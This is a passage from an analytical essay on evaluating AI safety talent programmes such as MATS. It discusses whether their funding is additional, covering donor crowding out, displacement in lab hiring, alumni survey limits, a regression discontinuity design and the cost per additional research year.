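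The Dutch also have a tax deduction that people can claim for their own training, which is a closer parallel. *Using Tax Deductions to Promote Lifelong Learning* (2017) used jumps in tax rates to see how people responded when the deduction was worth more. The probability of claiming it rose by 10% among single people with high incomes, but those with low incomes did not respond. A deduction arrives after the trainee has paid for the course, so it is little help to someone who can't afford the course. A fellow receives a stipend during training and might respond quite differently.

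Couples, meanwhile, moved their claims to whichever partner would save more tax, which can look like extra training when it is only extra paperwork.

Funding training through nonprofits also makes the labs' response harder to detect. Suppose Anthropic runs a smaller fellowship than it otherwise would because it can hire from MATS. An evaluator who compared accepted and rejected MATS applicants, as Martins compared firms, would miss this. The rejected applicants would have fewer places to apply for at Anthropic, so more of them would go untrained, and the evaluator would overestimate how much training MATS adds. Comparisons with Dutch 39-year-olds were misleading in the same way.

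### When one donor replaces another

A grant can also replace money from other donors, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a foundation gives a training nonprofit $1 million and other donors respond by giving it $300,000 less. The nonprofit is only $700,000 better off, so the grant has crowded out donations equal to 30% of its value. This may also happen because the nonprofit stops looking for other money once the grant arrives.

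In AI safety, a grant from Coefficient Giving to MATS could either reduce or increase what other donors give. Coefficient Giving is so much larger than other funders that a small donor might assume it will fund MATS and give to something else. Another donor might see the grant as evidence that MATS is good, and give more. One could test which happens by comparing the other income of nonprofits that won a grant with that of nonprofits that narrowly missed one.

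Replacing another safety donor's money does less harm than replacing a lab's, as long as the donor gives the $300,000 to another safety project. A lab might spend the same savings on more chips. A foundation could try to prevent either by matching what others give, as American states typically do when they ask firms to pay half the cost of training. But a firm or donor that already planned to spend the money can meet that condition without spending any more.

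## How much AI safety training would have happened anyway

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. A donor also needs to know how many of them would be doing so if MATS had rejected them, and none of the main programmes has published a comparison that could show this.

### Where alumni go

MATS gave the 80% figure in two adverts for its summer 2026 fellowship, applying it to all alumni in one and only to those who had graduated before 2025 in the other. It had trained 446 fellows by then. The narrower claim is easier to believe, because most fellows stay on for a funded extension and many of those from 2025 would still have been living on MATS stipends. MATS did not explain in either advert how many alumni it had traced or what it counts as working in safety.

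Other programmes are no clearer. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term. Talos, a policy fellowship, does give the numbers behind its reported success rate of 70%.

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay independently reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. He judged that about the same share had stayed in AI safety as MATS reports for its own alumni. He estimated that about 30 fellows worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He made these judgements quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of a safety job, and regards them as a rough guide.

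| Group | Outcome | Number behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security | Not given |
| LASR Labs alumni | 90% in AI safety or security | Not given |
| BlueDot graduates | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not given |
| Talos alumni | 70% success rate | 58 of 83 |
| Alumni of nine fellowships | 4.5% at frontier labs, outside safety teams | About 30 of 647 |
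| Past Anthropic fellows | Over 35% joined Anthropic's safety work | Not given |

Clay's 4.5% leaves out the labs' safety teams, so the total share at frontier labs must be higher. Kidd's estimate that 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs may also miss some people. Someone from MATS has said elsewhere that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 80% work in safety, that ratio would put 10% in capabilities, presumably many of them at other companies.

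The programmes also share alumni. In Clay's data, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. A fifth of the alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, went on to another fellowship. If someone does ERA, then MATS, and then joins METR, both programmes can report a success, but the field has gained at most one researcher.

### What surveys of influence leave out

In 2023, Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The respondents, apparently 329 of them, included staff at AI labs and at technical and policy organisations. They listed the four most important influences on their careers, without prompting, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named university groups, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences, which means that much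 of the result concerns recruitment and careers advice, not research training.

The survey shows that these programmes are well known and that people in the field value them, but not how many people they brought in. If every keen newcomer attended a fellowship that changed nobody's career, most people in the field would still have been through it, and many would sincerely remember it as important. The team also mostly surveyed people who had entered the field or were on their way in, so it learned little about those who took the same courses and left.

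The career of Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, shows how influence differs from additionality. He calls a career grant and the GovAI fellowship very important to his career, but thinks he would probably have entered the field eventually without them. They made him useful much sooner. He could truthfully list both among his top four influences, but an evaluator should credit them with a few extra months or years of work, not with his whole career.

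In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 14% said MATS had brought publication forward by one to six months, and 10% by more than six months.

Those answers combine "possibly" with "probably", which are very different claims. If all 72 respondents answered the question, about 56 of the roughly 157 alumni MATS contacted gave one of these two answers. Because only 46% responded, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others would have agreed, to 90%, if all of them would have. Even with a full response, alumni would still be guessing what would have happened otherwise, and some would be judging a programme that had paid them and introduced them to their employer.

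In the survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come to MATS without a stipend. People willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are probably among those most likely to have entered safety research another way, so some of what MATS achieves may come from selecting them rather than training them.

The survey is now two years old, and Kidd says that MATS is working on an updated analysis. A later survey, from 2025, suggests that results appear slowly. MATS's figures for each cohort imply that 77% of respondents from the fourth to seventh cohorts had published something since the fellowship, compared with 36% from the eighth, the most recent. This survey also has no comparison group, and some of the papers would presumably have appeared anyway.

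AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. For *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb traced 101 participants from three camps. It compared how much safety research each person had done before and after the camp, then judged whether those who did more afterwards would have done so without it. Arb concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly become researchers. AI Safety Camp reported a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

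This is better than asking participants, because someone else made the judgement and considered what participants were doing beforehand. But the assessors still had to guess what would have happened without the camp. The camp also attracts people who are already interested and may do more research over time without any help. In Clay's data, nine people had moved directly between the camp and MATS, a much more expensive programme that may deserve part of the credit for some of these researchers.

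### Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to the field audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published results for a comparison group. Two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results, and one had published a full cost per outcome. None had decided how to measure success before a cohort began. The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, to publish its own assessment the same week. That assessment reports a response rate and a cost per outcome but has no comparison group. ML4Good says it will try to follow up with applicants it rejects for its next cohort.

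As the specialist pointed out, a placement rate measures neither additionality nor displacement. To estimate how many careers are additional, the specialist proposed a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who just made the cutoff with those who just missed it. If *Y* is 1 for someone working full time in AI safety 18 months after the decision and 0 for anyone else, *s* is the application score, and *c* is the cutoff, then

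effect = (average *Y* as *s* approaches *c* from above) − (average *Y* as *s* approaches *c* from below)

Applicants just above and just below the line should be almost equally able and keen, so a sudden jump in *Y* there is probably due to the programme. The method needs no survey, because LinkedIn usually shows where a person works. Programmes already hold the scores, but would need applicants' consent, or another sound legal basis, to use them for research.

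If some applicants decline their places and others get in from the waiting list, the evaluator has to adjust for it. Suppose 90% of applicants just above the admission cutoff take part, compared with 20% of those just below it, and 60% of those just above end up in safety work, compared with 45% of those just below. Being above the cutoff raises participation by 70 percentage points and safety work by 15, so participation raises the chance of safety work by 15/0.7, or about 21 percentage points.

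The method depends on scores doing a poor job of separating applicants near the cutoff, which seems likely. One senior researcher's first impressions of 60 junior safety researchers often differed from later ratings of the same people by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Of the two who turned out strongest, one had seemed somewhat above average at first and the other below average.

MATS would be harder to study this way than the proposal suggests, because it has no single cutoff. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and roughly the 600 with the highest scores went forward to the mentors. But mentors almost never ranked applicants who had barely passed this score cutoff, so passing it hardly changed their chance of a fellowship.

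MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on its waiting list. Those on the waiting list may be a poor comparison group for those accepted, because each mentor had their own cutoff. Most of the roughly 100 mentors took only one or two fellows, so comparing the last person accepted with the first person waitlisted would often mean comparing a mentor's first and second choices, who may not be closely matched.

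Small cohorts also make the effect hard to measure. If 70% of the accepted group and 50% of the near-misses went into safety work, an evaluator would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 70% and 60% would take about 350 in each group. A regression discontinuity would need even more people, because it relies on those closest to the admissions cutoff. LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so the specialist recommended pooling data from several programmes.

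Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may get into Astra or LASR, or reapply to MATS and succeed. Comparing them with accepted applicants would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next-best programme, or of starting earlier, and both could be small even if fellowships as a whole have a large effect. This comparison is useful to a donor choosing between MATS and LASR, but much less useful to Coefficient Giving, which could stop funding several such programmes at once.

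### Kidd's replies

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. It picks the strongest applicants and doesn't aim for every hire to be someone who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. Elsewhere, Kidd has said he emphasises speed because it takes a long time to produce a researcher, many people drop out, and mentors are scarce. He thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

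Kidd would expect the best applicants to take a better option, such as a job at METR or the British institute, if they had one. It is fair to infer that those who accept the fellowship have no better option at the time, but we can't infer where they would have been a year later without it.

An evaluator could also compare how long fellows and near-misses took to find their first safety job. If fellows took eight months on average and near-misses took 14, the programme saved fellows six months on average.

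Kidd's other points apply more to a randomised trial, which some people in the discussion had suggested, than to a study of past applicants. Because mentors choose their own fellows, MATS can't make them accept someone who won a lottery. He thinks very powerful AI may be only a few years away, so even slightly weaker fellows could do lasting damage by wasting the best mentors' time. The results he cares about most, such as new organisations and senior appointments, typically come 6 to 18 months after the fellowship.

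A study of old applications would not change who gets a place, and the 18 months have already passed for MATS's cohorts from 2022 to 2024. A lottery could also sacrifice less than Kidd fears if mentors used it only to choose between applicants they liked equally. But a lottery in a single cohort could detect only a large effect, so I expect the retrospective study to be more worthwhile.

Coefficient Giving may already know more than the public does. Kidd says it has conducted several detailed investigations of MATS but has not published them. He at first doubted that an independent evaluator would do better, because judging the work requires detailed knowledge of AI safety, then clarified that he would prefer an independent analysis if a capable team could do it. Capable evaluators are hard to hire, but finding out whether rejected applicants now have safety jobs requires no special knowledge.

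### The most successful fellows

Someone who selects participants for ML4Good raised a different objection. In a group of 15, the best three often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the programme exists mainly for them. It admits the rest because nobody can predict exactly who the best three will be. A comparison at the cutoff covers only the weakest people admitted, who hardly ever turn out to be the best.

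The specialist answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. This is plausible, but a smaller difference to an exceptional person's career can still produce a large benefit.

Suppose 99 fellows each do work worth one unit, and one exceptional fellow does work worth 99. A study at the cutoff finds that 30% of the ordinary fellows' work would not have happened without the programme. An evaluator who applied this rate to everyone would credit the programme with 59 units. The true figure would be 40 if only 10% of the exceptional fellow's work depended on the programme, and 89 if 60% did. An accurate estimate for the ordinary fellows would therefore still leave the total very uncertain.

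MATS may have changed Marius Hobbhahn's work in AI safety without bringing him into the field. He already had a grant for safety research and had paused his doctorate before he joined MATS in early 2023. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and he says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. If he is right, a study that recorded only whether people worked in safety would miss one of the most useful things MATS has done.

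A cutoff study is especially relevant to a donor deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, because the extra ten people will resemble those it covers. Deciding whether MATS should exist also requires other evidence, such as the history of each organisation its alumni founded. Jesse Hoogland, for instance, thinks the research agenda of his organisation, Timaeus, would probably have come about without MATS, but more than a year later.

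### The cost of an additional year of safety work

The cost of training depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Suppose a programme spends $6 million on 100 fellows. Seventy of them go into safety work for five years, but 50 of those 70 would have done so six months later without the programme.

1. Counting all 70, the programme produces 350 years of safety work, at about $17,000 a year.
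2. The 20 who would never have entered the field add five years each, or 100 years. The other 50 add six months each, or 25 years. The cost of each additional year is $48,000.
3. If 40% of both groups take lab posts that equally good people would have filled, only 75 of the 125 years are additional. Each then costs $80,000.

In general, the cost per additional year is

*K* / [(1 − *d*)(*AT* + *Bg*)]

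where *K* is the cost of the programme, *A* the number who would not have entered, *T* the years each of them works, *B* the number who enter early, *g* how many years early they are, and *d* the share who displace someone else. The next table varies the number who would have entered anyway.

| Would have entered six months later, out of 70 | Additional years | Cost of each | Cost of each with 40% displacement |
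|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | $17,000 | $29,000 |
| 30 | 215 | $28,000 | $47,000 |
| 50 | 125 | $48,000 | $80,000 |
| 60 | 80 | $75,000 | $125,000 |
| All 70 | 35 | $171,000 | $286,000 |

All five rows have the same placement rate of 70%, so a donor who knew only that rate could be wrong about the cost by a factor of ten. The bottom row shows what Kidd's emphasis on speed would imply if taken literally, which is that every fellow would have entered the field anyway, but half a year later. Bringing them in a full year sooner, rather than half a year, would halve the cost. Speed also makes up more of the benefit if careers in safety research are short. If AI systems take over the work after two years instead of five, the additional years in the main example fall from 125 to 65, and 25 of those still come from the 50 early entrants.

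*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses a similar measure, the number of quality-adjusted research years a programme adds per $1 million. Without the quality adjustment, $80,000 per research year is equivalent to 12.5 research years per $1 million. The paper's tentative results rank student groups and undergraduate research stipends above directly funding a talented scientist for a year, but these results also depend on assumptions about what the students would otherwise have done.

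These costs exclude salaries. If a donor also has to pay $150,000 a year to employ a researcher at a nonprofit, an additional year costs $230,000 in the main example.

The 40% displacement rate is invented, and the true rate probably differs a lot between jobs. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they are extremely selective and turn away promising candidates. One hiring manager in the field reported at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified straight away, and another organisation had 670 applications for a single post. A fellow who gets one of these junior jobs has very likely displaced somebody. But some posts stay empty for months, and a fellow who fills one of those adds nearly a full researcher to the field.

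Displacement also matters less if the fellow is better than the runner-up, or if the runner-up finds another safety job. Employers could help measure displacement by telling evaluators, at the time of each hire, whom they would otherwise have chosen. 80,000 Hours has come close to this by reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't considering until 80,000 Hours introduced them.

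### Whether labs would replace donors

The third premise of the substitution argument is that labs would train more people if donors withdrew. A study of MATS applicants could not test this, because donors would still be funding everyone else.

The nearest thing to a test came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund, a large donor to AI safety, stopped making payments. Kidd told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that there had been money everywhere that summer, and that MATS, which never took any from FTX, was one of the few projects from that period to survive. Labs did not quickly fill the gap with safety fellowships, and Anthropic did not announce its pilot until two years later.

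This is weak evidence against the premise. The labs were much smaller and poorer then. Few of the people who moved to the Bay Area in summer 2022 found jobs there, according to Kidd, so labs may not have wanted many more trainees. Coefficient Giving also kept funding the field and gave MATS more over time, so not all donors withdrew.

AI Safety Camp has also come close to shutting down for lack of money. At one point it had €5,000 from a private donor and offers of $7,000 from five others, and needed another $21,000 to run even a minimal version the following year. That $21,000 is less than a third of the stipend Anthropic now pays a single fellow. The camp survived, but it has never had a grant from a major funder, and no lab adopted it when it ran short of money. We can infer little about MATS from this, though, because only a small share of the camp's participants become researchers, so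 a lab would gain few recruits from it.

Anthropic's programme might have grown faster without donors, so its growth doesn't settle the matter either. A cut in donor funding would provide better evidence if it affected only some subjects and was unrelated to the labs' own plans. Suppose donors stopped paying for 40 fellows in interpretability but continued to fund AI control, and over the next year the labs increased their own places from 20 to 45 in interpretability and from 20 to 30 in control. If places in both subjects would have grown by ten without the cut, the labs created 15 extra places in interpretability, replacing 38% of those donors had cut. An evaluator would have to check that the labs hadn't moved these places from control to interpretability.

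Outsiders could make a rough version of this comparison now if Anthropic published the number of fellows in each of its tracks. Donors pay for many safety fellowships but few, if any, in reinforcement learning or systems performance. If Anthropic's safety track grew more slowly than its other tracks as MATS expanded, that would suggest donor-funded training was replacing some of Anthropic's own, although Anthropic might also need the other skills more.

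A more direct test would be for MATS to ask each lab to pay the stipend and compute costs of the fellows its staff mentor, up to $62,000 per technical fellow. If a lab agreed, donors would know they had been covering costs the lab was willing to pay. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a lab that expected donors to give in could refuse even if it was willing to pay. Donors would have to leave some of those places empty for at least a year to see whether the lab changed its mind.
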